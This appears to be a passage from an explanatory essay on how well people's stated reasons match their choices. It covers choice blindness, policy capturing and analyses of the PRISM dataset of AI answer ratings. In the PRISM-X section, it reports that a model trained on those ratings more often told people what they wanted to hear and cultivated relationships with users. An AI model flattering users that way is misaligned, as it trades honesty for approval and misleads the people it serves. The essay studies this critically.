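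The sample is small, and because each person contributed four swaps, the 200 trials are not independent. Language models did most of the sorting, with some manual checking, and two responses to the same prompt can have a good deal in common, so the line between the second and third rows is probably blurry. The 91% is also not an error rate for ordinary ratings. Nobody swaps the responses in ordinary rating work, and the choice that a developer records is the one the person made. (People may choose differently if they see the same pair again, but that is a separate problem.)

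### Noticing without objecting

A person who does not object to a swap may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. On a computer, 41 participants chose between color photographs and another 23 between faces, with eight swaps each. They reported 56% of the photograph swaps and 60% of the face swaps as they happened. Afterward, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30 pairs. Participants identified about two-thirds of the swaps they had not reported (83% for photographs and 29% for faces). Their pupils had also widened more at those swaps than at their true choices.

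Those who kept quiet mostly said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Ten people in the photograph group never reported a swap, and eight of them said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. These eight knew the reasons were not why they had made their choice, so they were being cooperative rather than deceiving themselves. Something similar may have happened in Wu's experiment, where nine people never objected to the swaps but described them in a questionnaire at the end.

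Grassi and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the general validity of choice blindness. That seems too strong. Someone who hears about the trick and then looks at a sheet of pictures can work out which ones were wrong without having noticed at the time. And if Strandberg's participants had been humoring the experimenter, it is hard to see why their opinions were still different a week later, unless they had knowingly changed their minds.

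People may also partly notice that an answer has been altered. Rieznik and colleagues asked their online participants how confident they were in each answer on the screen. Confidence averaged 74 out of 100 for altered answers that people did not correct, and 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength.

In most of these experiments, people accepted a swap more readily when they cared less or were less sure. In the first experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, initial confidence averaged 56 out of 100 for the answers whose alteration people accepted, and 70 for those they corrected. In the Argentine experiment, each side was especially good at catching altered answers on its central issues, which were social programs and the distribution of wealth for government supporters and corruption for opposition supporters. Few people feel as strongly about how many caveats a chatbot should add to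 medical advice, so many would probably defend whichever option they were told they had chosen.

### What swapped choices reveal about real ones

Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that if people explain their real choices in the same way as choices they never made, they may be making up both explanations. In that case, anyone who claims that people report their reasons truthfully would need to argue for it.

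The rate at which people invent reasons after a swap is weak evidence of how often they invent reasons for choices they did make. People who can invent a reason may still give their real one when it fits the choice in front of them. A swap also removes the feature that the real reason referred to. Someone who chose a face for its smile cannot point to the smile in a photograph of a solemn woman, but could have pointed to it in the photograph they chose.

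The experiments undermine judging a reason by how well someone expresses it. Suppose that 70% of the comments in a survey give operative reasons. If fluent writing is just as common in the other 30%, then 70% of the fluent comments also give operative reasons, and a developer who keeps only the fluent ones does not raise that share. The same applies to length and a confident tone. The studies of faces and AI responses were too small to prove that real and invented reasons are exactly alike in these respects, but anyone who treats a polished comment as better evidence of what moved its writer needs to show that they differ.

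Specific detail in a stated reason is only a little more helpful. It can expose a mistake, as when someone praises a list of steps in a response that has none. But the participant who praised the muddled answer about Lucifer quoted it accurately, even though the quotation had nothing to do with the original choice.

People's confidence when they choose helps predict whether they will stand by the choice after a swap, so it is more informative than how confident they sound when they explain it. A survey could therefore ask how confident people are before asking for their reasons, and let them say they had no real preference. It could also keep both responses on the page while they write, and give them an easy way to report that the wrong one is marked as their choice.

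## How accurately people report what drives their choices

To measure how often people give the wrong reasons for choices nobody has tampered with, researchers need to estimate what drove those choices without relying on people's own explanations. The usual method is policy capturing, in which researchers collect many judgments from one person, estimate how much weight the person gave each feature of the cases, and compare those weights with the ones the person reports.

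### Fitting a formula to one person's judgments

Policy capturing grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, credit Hammond, Brunswik's student, with bringing the model to the study of clinical judgment. A doctor has to infer most diseases from cues, such as a fever or a test result, which act as the lens through which the doctor sees the disease. One half of the model describes how well each cue predicts the disease, and the other half describes how much the doctor relies on it. Policy capturing needs only the second half, so it suits questions of value, which may have no correct answer to compare the judgments with.

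The standard formula is:

> judgment = constant + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + error

Each weight is the amount by which the judgment changes when that feature goes up by one point and the others stay the same, so a feature with a large weight is a good candidate for an operative value. The error covers everything else, including carelessness and features that nobody measured. A regression finds the constant and the weights that keep the errors as small as possible overall. In *Guessing means*, a set of teaching notes, a judge predicts students' scores from two grades, and the best formula for the predictions is 55.3 plus 1.96 times the first grade plus 6 times the second. The judge apparently relied on the second grade about three times as heavily. (The example uses five predictions, which is enough to show the arithmetic and far too few to trust the weights.)

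Researchers commonly measure self-insight as the correlation between a person's fitted weights and her reported weights. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly across the features, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they run in opposite directions.

Suppose a participant rates 60 chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and someone has scored every answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, kindness and brevity. Afterward, she says that accuracy carried 60% of the weight in her ratings, kindness 30% and brevity 10%. The formula that best fits her ratings is:

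> rating = 10 + (2 × accuracy) + (2 × kindness) + (4 × brevity)

These weights add up to 8, so as percentages they are 25, 25 and 50. The average of each set is 33.3, and the correlation depends on how far each weight lies from that average:

| Feature | Reported weight | Fitted weight | Reported, from average | Fitted, from average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 | 25 | 26.7 | −8.3 | −222 |
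| Kindness | 30 | 25 | −3.3 | −8.3 | 28 |
| Brevity | 10 | 50 | −23.3 | 16.7 | −389 |

The products add up to −583. The squared distances from the average add up to 1,267 for the reported weights and 417 for the fitted ones. Dividing −583 by the square root of 1,267 × 417, which is about 726, gives a correlation of about −0.80, so she tended to report higher weights for the considerations that had lower fitted weights.

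A developer who relied on the respondent's account of her priorities would build a chatbot that favors answers she likes less. For example, suppose a thorough answer scores 9 for accuracy, 6 for kindness and 2 for brevity, and a quick one scores 5, 6 and 8. The formula fitted to her choices gives the thorough answer 48 and the quick one 64. Her reported weights would give them 69 and 55.

The correlation can also overstate how well people know their own weights. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) gives the example of two features with weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 in one set and 0.5001 and 0.4999 in another. The two sets correlate perfectly, although one feature has almost no weight in the first set and the features have nearly equal weight in the second. Likewise, if the participant's fitted weights had been 36, 33 and 31, her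 self-insight score would have been 1, even though she said that accuracy counted six times as much as brevity and it actually counted only slightly more. It is therefore also worth checking how far apart the stated and fitted weights are, and how many choices the difference would change.

### When features vary together

Long answers often contain more correct information, and this can make the fitted weights meaningless. In an extreme case, the brevity score of every answer in the survey is exactly 10 minus its accuracy score. If all the answers are equally kind, so that kindness can drop out, three different formulas give identical ratings:

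| Formula | What the person would care about |
|---|---|
| 10 + (2 × accuracy) + (4 × brevity) | Both, but brevity more |
| 30 + (2 × brevity) | Brevity alone |
| 50 − (2 × accuracy) | Accuracy, which she dislikes |

An answer that scores 9 for accuracy and 1 for brevity gets 32 from all three formulas. More ratings would help distinguish the formulas only if some answers were both short and accurate, or both long and wrong. In practice, accuracy and brevity are less closely related, so one formula fits best. But the estimates of the two weights then depend mostly on the few unusual answers, and a handful of careless ratings can change the result.

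*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* notes that statistical measures of a feature's importance often disagree when features are correlated. It recommends the plain weight from the formula because this should stay the same however the features vary together. That seems like the right measure, but it is still hard to estimate when there are few cases to separate the features.

The common solution is to invent cases in which the features vary independently, at the cost of some very odd cases. Hammond championed Brunswik's "representative design", which favors cases like those people actually meet. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, compromised when they generated imaginary high schools at random for a study of school choice. They ruled out some combinations that nobody would believe, such as the lowest pass rate on state tests with the highest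 average score on the ACT, a college entrance exam. (A stricter approach is to change one feature of a case and hold the rest fixed.)

The harm done by a wrong self-report also depends on how features vary together. John and Edwards explain that when features are unrelated or tend to rise together, almost any set of weights ranks the options in much the same order. Weights matter when an option that is better in one way is worse in another. Serious contenders usually involve such tradeoffs, since options that are worse in every way are easy to reject. A participant's misreported weights would do little harm if accurate answers were also short and kind, but she often has to give up one of these qualities for another.

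### The older evidence for partial self-insight

In *Comparison of Bayesian and Regression Approaches to the Study of Information Processing in Judgment* (1971), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed early studies of this kind and concluded that people tended to report spreading their attention over many features when a few accounted for most of their judgments. People overstated the importance of minor features and understated that of major ones.

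In 1978, John and Edwards objected to the emphasis on "serious discrepancies" between reported and fitted weights. They cited many newer studies in which the two agreed well, and considered the 1971 conclusions no longer justifiable, "if they ever were". They had some stake in the answer, because they were writing about decision tools that often rely on people's reported weights, but they were right that the record was mixed.

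Part of the problem may be that people find it hard to put numbers on what they know. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, gave people the easier task of recognizing their own fitted weights among other people's. Many could, which suggests that they knew more about their judgments than their reported weights showed.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a similar test in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognizing the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. This casts doubt on stated policies as accounts of doctors' thinking, since doctors should find their own words familiar.

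A mismatch does not necessarily mean that the person lacks insight, either. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two attempts to recover a person's policy, one from her judgments and one from her description. Either attempt can go wrong, because the researchers may have fitted the wrong kind of formula or asked for the weights in a way that confused her.

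### Homes, movies and a better test

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tried to fix the first of these problems. They argue that earlier researchers understated self-insight by assuming that everyone weighs all the features and adds the results, as in the standard formula. Many people take shortcuts instead. Someone might choose between two homes by counting the features on which each is better, regardless of how much better. If a researcher fits a formula that accounts for the size of each difference, the estimated weights will be distorted, and the person's accurate report may look mistaken.

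The researchers therefore allowed for three shortcuts: using a single feature, giving equal weight to every feature that counts at all, and noting only which option is better on each feature. The possible combinations of these shortcuts, together with the standard method, gave six ways of choosing. For each participant, the researchers estimated the probability of each method and averaged the fitted weights across methods in proportion to those probabilities. Only 40% of participants turned out to use the standard method. In tests on simulated people whose methods were known, the procedure identified the right shortcuts more than 80% of the time.

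The five studies had 1,144 participants after exclusions, from American samples recruited to match the country in age, race and gender. In three of them, each person made 100 choices between two options, which were compared in a table on nine features. Two used imaginary homes to rent, with features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real movies, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing but not that they would have to report on it. Afterward, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature and said which shortcuts they had used.

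For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for movies. About half the people choosing homes had an easy task, because they relied on a single feature and only had to remember which one. Without them and the 15% who did the same for movies, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for movies.

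People knew less about their method of choosing. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported the whole combination of shortcuts they had or had not used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. So a participant may well know that she cared most about accuracy and still be wrong about whether she traded it off against other things.

Two more studies tested whether people were working out their weights from their own choices, as an outsider could. This more directly challenges Nisbett and Wilson, who thought that people explain their choices with theories they share with everyone else. Each new participant watched all the choices of one earlier participant and then estimated that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. These observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, well below the people who had made the choices. Observers who were demographically similar to the person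 they watched did no better than the rest. The people choosing may still have drawn on private knowledge of their own habits, and Morris and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out. If a report is accurate, it hardly matters to someone collecting reasons whether it came from introspection or from this kind of self-knowledge.

The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The same specialists predicted almost exactly how many participants would report their shortcuts correctly, so they did not underestimate participants on every measure.

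Morris and colleagues also attribute the older findings to small student samples and to choices with nothing at stake. The second explanation is less convincing, because their participants were most accurate about imaginary homes and least accurate about movies, the only choice that had a consequence. The lower accuracy for movies may have a statistical cause. Good plots and good dialogue probably go together in real films, which would make the fitted weights less certain and lower the correlation even for someone with perfect insight.

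Individuals' accuracy ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the difference. People who described themselves as insightful or reflective were not reliably more accurate, so an organizer cannot identify participants with good self-insight by asking them whether they have it.

### Less accurate reports about schools

Cash and Oppenheimer reached a much less favorable conclusion. Their participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools with seven features, and then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature. Across four studies, the average correlation between these percentages and the fitted weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Parents of high school students did no better than a mixed group of parents and non-parents.

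To see how people with perfect insight would score, the researchers simulated people who chose strictly according to the weights that real participants had reported. In the first three studies, their correlation averaged only 0.77 to 0.79, because 14 choices are too few to recover anyone's weights exactly. Real participants scored well below that. The benchmark is a little harsh, though, because the simulated people always picked the school with the highest score and made no careless errors.

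The two sets of correlations also measure different things. Morris and colleagues calculated each correlation across one person's nine weights, so a high correlation means that she knew which features mattered most to her. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated each correlation across people for a single feature, so a high correlation means that people who said they cared more than others about a feature such as graduation rates did give it more weight. People can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. If everyone puts graduation rates first and says so, each person knows her own priorities, but small differences between their reports may be noise.

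Developers who use public input need the first kind of accuracy to learn what people care about most, and the second to learn how groups of people differ. The evidence for the second kind is weaker.

Cash and Oppenheimer also found that the weights people reported would have led to a different school from the fitted weights in 16% to 21% of choices. They consider this too high, and for a decision about a child's education it may be. But the two sets of weights still led to the same school about four times out of five, with three schools to choose from.

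### Moral questions about AI

Both sets of researchers gave people a table of features and later asked about those same features. But a participant in a survey about AI reads a block of text. If a chatbot's reply to someone worried about a friend's drinking irritates her, she has to work out whether the cause was the tone, the length, or the suggestion that the friend see a doctor. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of features that nobody has listed for them.

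Some evidence covers influences that no table would list. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) gave 727 people tasks that produce 11 classic biases, such as the halo effect, in which one good quality makes everything else about a person or thing seem better. People then reported whether and how each bias had affected them. The correlation between reported and actual influence was between 0.3 and 0.45, lower than for homes or movies but well above zero. Being asked directly about each influence gave these participants an advantage over somebody who writes a comment under a ranking, who may never consider whether a neat layout made the advice seem sounder.

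Direct tests of self-insight in moral judgment are scarce. Cushman and colleagues' experiment with Evan and the boxcar comes closest, though it tested whether people could name a consideration, not how much weight they thought it carried. People were much better at explaining judgments based on the action principle than those based on the intention principle. Lenient scoring does not explain this gap, because 95% of the explanations that accounted for the judgments relied on the principle the researchers had in mind. The gap suggests that self-insight varies across moral questions.

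People may be less accurate about motives that embarrass them. *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) describes five experiments, with 2,191 people, that compared how much participants said they wanted various outcomes with what their choices revealed. Their reports closely matched their choices, even when the motive was to benefit others. The reports were more accurate than observers' guesses, and they changed accordingly when the experimenters shifted participants' preferences. But people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misstate how much they cared about others.

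Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues found the same pattern in memory in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*. Across five experiments with 3,190 people, participants tended to recall being more generous than they had been, even when they could earn money by remembering correctly. This happened mainly among those who had violated their own standards. The invented participant who rejects only jokes about her own party may make the same kind of error if she believes that both parties deserve the same treatment. Someone who openly thinks her party should get special protection has less reason to misremember, so her report may be more accurate.

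Unfamiliarity with a choice may not make people's reports much less accurate. In the studies of homes and movies, people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate about how they had made them. But participants may have no stable weights to report. A person who has never thought about how much an AI agent should spend without asking may care mostly about convenience in the first ten cases, then read one in which the agent books the wrong flight, and care mostly about caution from then on. A single formula fitted to all her judgments would average the two sets of weights, so her report would look inaccurate if it described only her later view. Fitting the first and second halves of her judgments separately would show whether her weights had changed, but she would have to judge many more cases than most surveys include.

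## What people say they want from AI and what their ratings reward

A chatbot's answer does not come with a list of its features, as the homes and schools in those studies did. The best evidence on how what people say compares with how they rate such answers comes from PRISM, a public dataset of what participants said they wanted from an AI, how they then rated real answers, and the reasons they gave for their choices.

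### The PRISM dataset

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through an online platform. Participants began with a survey, in which they used sliders to show how far they agreed that it is important for an AI to be factual, helpful, well written, safe, creative, open to different viewpoints, and in line with their own values. They also wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave.

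Most participants then had about six conversations with chatbots, some about anything they liked and others about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model. Afterward, participants rated how well the highest-scoring answer had done on each attribute from the survey, and how important each attribute had been in their choice. Kirk and colleagues found that these importance ratings, which are the participants' stated reasons, correlated only weakly with what the same people had called important in the survey.

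PRISM collected its conversations in November and December 2023, using models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 that are now long out of date. It instructed the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, to save participants' time and to limit the effect of length on ratings. Current models can write answers several pages long, so PRISM's findings about length may not apply to them, and could even reverse.

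### Features that raised ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 29,347 opening answers, rated by the 1,396 participants who went on to have conversations. It uses a form of policy capturing that pools everyone's ratings, compares only answers to the same message, and adjusts for which model wrote each answer and where the answer appeared on the screen. It measures 12 features of the text, seven of them designed to match the survey's attributes. The table shows some of the results. Each figure is the change in rating, in points, when a feature rises by one standard deviation (roughly a typical difference between answers to the same message) and the other features stay the same.

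| Feature of the answer | Matching attribute in the survey | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the participant's message | Helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Refusals and phrases like "as an AI" | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off sentences | Well written and coherent | +1.58 |
| Numbers and capitalized words | Factual and informative | −0.51 |
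| Warnings and caveats | Safe | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had no question about it. Length may have been a cue in the sense of Brunswik's lens model, a visible sign of something readers cared about, so the association does not establish a hidden bias. When answers have only about 50 words, a longer one can often include a fact or an example that a shorter one has to leave out, and participants did tend to describe longer answers as more factual. Separating the effect of length from that of content would require padding answers without adding information and checking whether their ratings still rose. Chen and colleagues could not do this because they used existing answers.

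### Stated priorities under two measures

If people know what they care about, those who call an attribute important should reward it more than others do. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting the weight on each feature depend on the participant's stated priority:

> weight on a feature = average weight + (γ × stated priority)

A participant's stated priority for an attribute is how far she rated it above or below her average for all seven attributes, measured in standard deviations of her own ratings. This corrects for people who rate everything as important. If γ (gamma) is zero, stated priorities make no difference to what people reward.

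Averaged across the seven attributes, γ was 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even a real effect of this size would be tiny, since the highest and lowest ratings in a typical conversation were 52 points apart. Helpfulness came closest to an exception. A participant who placed helpfulness one standard deviation above her average gave about 4.4 points for similarity to her message, compared with the usual 3.7, but a difference this size could easily be chance when testing seven attributes.

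Chen and colleagues found a much closer match between stated priorities and ratings when they replaced their text measures with other people's opinions. The text measures alone would suggest that people have almost no idea what they reward. For the new measures, they took a random half of the participants and calculated how factual, safe, creative and so on these people had found each of the 21 models, after removing the part of those opinions that the raters' own priorities could explain. They then compared these measures with the other half's ratings of the same models. γ averaged 0.93, or 0.85 when they put both kinds of measure into one formula. Participants in the second half who gave factuality a relatively high priority also gave relatively high ratings to models that the first half had found factual, without having seen the first half's opinions.

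The same sliders therefore look almost uninformative by one measure and somewhat informative by the other. Even the better result is modest. In the combined formula, it was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and good writing (1.43), but it could be due to chance for creativity and for fit with the participant's values. Without any personal information, Chen and colleagues could predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher 65.8% of the time, and adding the participant's priorities in this form raised that by only 0.02 percentage points. They planned the test with text measures in advance but added the full comparison later, so the comparison needs repeating on new data.

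### Four explanations for the mismatch

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the weak link between priorities and ratings, which can all be true to some extent.

One possible explanation is poor self-insight. If people did not know what they valued, their stated priorities should not match their ratings under any sensible measure, and they did not match. But PRISM is poorly suited to detecting self-insight because the analysis compares participants with one another, as Cash and Oppenheimer's study of schools does. The survey also left few differences to analyze, since average importance scores for helpfulness, factuality and good writing were all between 87 and 90 out of 100.

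A fairer test would compare each person's priorities with their own weights, as Morris and colleagues did for homes, but six conversations are too few to estimate one person's weights. When Chen and colleagues estimated each participant's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.02. Correlations were almost as low in simulations where participants did have stable weights, so this result does not show that people lack them. A statistical model of all the participants together suggests that people do differ in stable ways, most of all on length. If people's weights on length follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Chen and colleagues estimated, about one person in eleven prefers the shorter of two otherwise similar answers.

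Mismatched measures seem to explain more of the gap between stated preferences and ratings. The text measure for factuality counted numbers and capitalized words, so an answer full of invented dates would score very well. People who value facts have no reason to rate an answer higher for its capitalized words, and the measure had almost no connection with how factual participants thought an answer was. Only two of the seven text measures clearly tracked the impression they were supposed to capture.

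It may be impossible to find one good measure of factuality, because people mean different things by it. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read the instructions that PRISM participants had written for an imaginary AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. But some of the people who asked for it wanted cited sources or expert consensus, others wanted to hear every side and decide for themselves, and a few wanted facts they thought political correctness had suppressed. An answer that pleases one of these groups could annoy another, even though all of them would set the factuality slider to the maximum.

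People also cannot reward accuracy they do not recognize. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another participant dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. All three may have wanted the truth, and may well have rated the answers by how true they seemed. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would still teach it to make mistakes that sound right.

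General quality could also produce a misleading match. Models that participants found factual were usually the ones they found helpful and well written too (the average correlation between attributes across the 21 models was 0.92), so a participant who seems to reward factuality might just like good models. Chen and colleagues checked this by removing the part of the opinions that all seven attributes had in common, and γ stayed clearly above zero, at 0.29. They also paired each priority with opinions about a different attribute, and the average fell to −0.06, so some of the match is specific to the attribute. But participants gave these opinions only about answers they had chosen. Averaging many people's opinions also produces a steadier measure than counting words in one answer, which may explain part of the difference between 0.09 and 0.93.

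The last explanation is that people want different things in different contexts. A standard deviation of length was worth 1.68 points more in controversial conversations than in unguided ones, while similarity to the participant's message was worth 1.43 points less. Participants also rated refusals less harshly when the subject was controversial. Someone who says safety matters most to her may be thinking of medical questions, and may sensibly ignore it when she asks for a recipe. One slider can't show that her priorities vary, so her ratings will seem to contradict what she said even if she knows exactly what she wants in each case.

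### What people said in their own words

After each conversation, participants could write what had been good or bad about it. Chen and colleagues used software to search these comments for phrases such as "too long" and "more detail", and found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% for shorter ones.

Unlike the sliders, these requests predicted ratings. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. For someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation, the estimated benefit of length would disappear (5.56 minus 6.16 points), though hardly anyone can have asked that often. The pattern held when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations, so participants were not just explaining a rating they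 had already given. Relative priorities on the seven sliders did not detectably improve the prediction.

Oddly, requests did not predict ratings in the conversation they were about. This may be because the comments covered the whole conversation, while the analysis used only ratings of the opening answers. The software that identified requests also missed about four in five of those a human reader would have found, and roughly a quarter of the ones it flagged were mistakes. Even so, the results suggest that many participants knew they cared about length and said so when given space to comment. A survey limited to whether answers should be "helpful" will miss this preference.

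The reasons that participants gave with sliders are harder to interpret. People who said they had chosen an answer because it was factual also tended to rate it as factual, and their reasons matched these ratings far more closely than they matched anything measured in the text. But the two questions were worded almost identically, and participants answered them together, after making their choice. They may have been reporting the impression that drove the choice, or just repeating themselves. Participants also gave similar reasons from one conversation to the next, which could mean that they knew their own values or that they had a favorite explanation.

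Ratings can also reward qualities that few people ask for. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the PRISM ratings and brought back 530 of the original participants two years later to compare it blind with a standard version. They preferred the trained model, so the old ratings still had some value. Training on each person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's, which fits the difficulty of estimating individual weights from a few conversations. But the trained models wrote longer answers, more often told people what they wanted to hear, and did more to build a relationship with the user. By Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's count, only 3% of participants had asked for an AI that seeks relationships. The returning participants may have enjoyed that warmth without thinking a chatbot ought to have it. If so, their ratings reflected an operative value they did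 not endorse.

### Whether a rating reflects a preference

So far the ratings have been the standard for judging what people say. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should first check whether a rating reflects any preference at all. They divide ratings into four kinds and illustrate them with cases in which a PRISM participant gave the same answer, from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart:

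| Kind of rating | What is behind it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | A routine greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | An answer that only repeated the question, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
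| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | An answer that agreed with a political opinion, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

They propose using consistency tests to tell these apart. A developer can show people the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, or compare ratings of different items that involve the same value. On their account, someone who changes her rating of an identical item may have no attitude toward it, and someone who changes it after a rewording has probably constructed a preference. None of these tests would identify a person who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "kind" when the developer meant "informative".

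The 44 cases in the table are weak evidence about how common each kind is. Ghafouri and colleagues picked them because the scores disagreed, and sorted them by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They matched the message, the answer and the model, but not the other answers on the screen, and a plain greeting may deserve a higher score beside a broken answer than beside a charming one. Some pairs may not come from separate occasions, because PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model after the opening message, and short answers could easily have been identical. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe also include a score of exactly 50, which might mean that the participant never moved the slider. Such problems still make the ratings less trustworthy, but they would not show that the participants had no preferences.

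The evidence on rewording comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. This looks like a serious failure of judgment, or a slip, but some smaller differences may be reasonable. The two reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, so raters as a group apparently saw a difference that the researchers did not.

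Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking figure is that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. They did not measure inconsistency by asking anyone the same question twice. They grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated:

> inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ variance expected if the same number of her ratings were picked at random

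Measuring consistency by the variance of ratings within a theme can penalize good judgment. Suppose a theme contains five requests about privacy, ranging from where a famous executive went to college to where a stranger lives. A careful rater might give them 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100, while someone who gives all five a 90 counts as perfectly consistent. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, perhaps partly because someone who rates nearly everything in a theme close to the top of the scale has little room to vary.

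The flips came from simulated panels of five raters, where a request counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict on 17 requests compared with panels drawn from everyone, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The choice of raters clearly affects the verdicts, as it would in any small panel with divided opinions. But the reversals don't show that the removed raters lacked real preferences, or that the verdicts are better without them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would produce a better model.

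### Asking the same person twice

A more direct test is to show people the same pair of answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The answers came from much newer models than those in PRISM, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, though in some of the remaining comparisons they may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this gap could be due to chance, but it fits the choice blindness experiments, in which people were more likely to notice that an answer had been altered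 if they had been sure of it.

People can be more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order after a long gap, every new rating was within one point of the old one. That is a lenient standard, but the result suggests that careless reading does not fully explain why people change their preferences.

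This limits how well anyone's reasons can match her choices. Suppose a participant has a usual preference in every comparison, follows it with probability *p*, and never calls a tie. She agrees with herself if she follows her usual preference both times or departs from it both times, so a 68% rate of agreement means:

> p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8

On these assumptions, even a perfect account of her values would fail to predict one in five of her choices. A developer who treated every mismatch as a rationalization would mistake noise in her choices for a fault in her explanation.

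Averaging over many people removes much of this noise. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its ratings into random halves and found that the preferences estimated from each half were nearly identical, with reliabilities of 0.975 when the ads were labeled and 0.966 when they were not. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that most people share. If most raters give an answer extra points for sounding authoritative, the average will very reliably do the same. So ratings are an imperfect record of operative values too, and when a participant's stated reason conflicts with her rating, the rating may be the less accurate guide to her values.

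## Turning public statements and choices into written principles

General statements of values and ratings of particular answers can each mislead, but a developer writing a constitution has to turn one or both into principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, developed by Huang and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (a nonprofit), people write and vote on general statements, and researchers edit the popular ones into principles. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) started with people's choices between AI responses and had a language model propose principles that would explain them. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) added people's written reasons for their choices and called the method Grounded Constitutional AI.

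| Method | What people supply | What keeps a principle in | Where a rationalization can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | General statements, and votes on them | Agreement among voters | When people write statements or agree with plausible ones |
| Inverse | Choices between responses | How well it predicts the choices | When a language model guesses the reason |
| Grounded | Choices with written reasons, plus general statements | Prediction (for reasons) or similar wording (for statements) | When people write reasons, and when a language model rephrases them |

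### Voting on general statements

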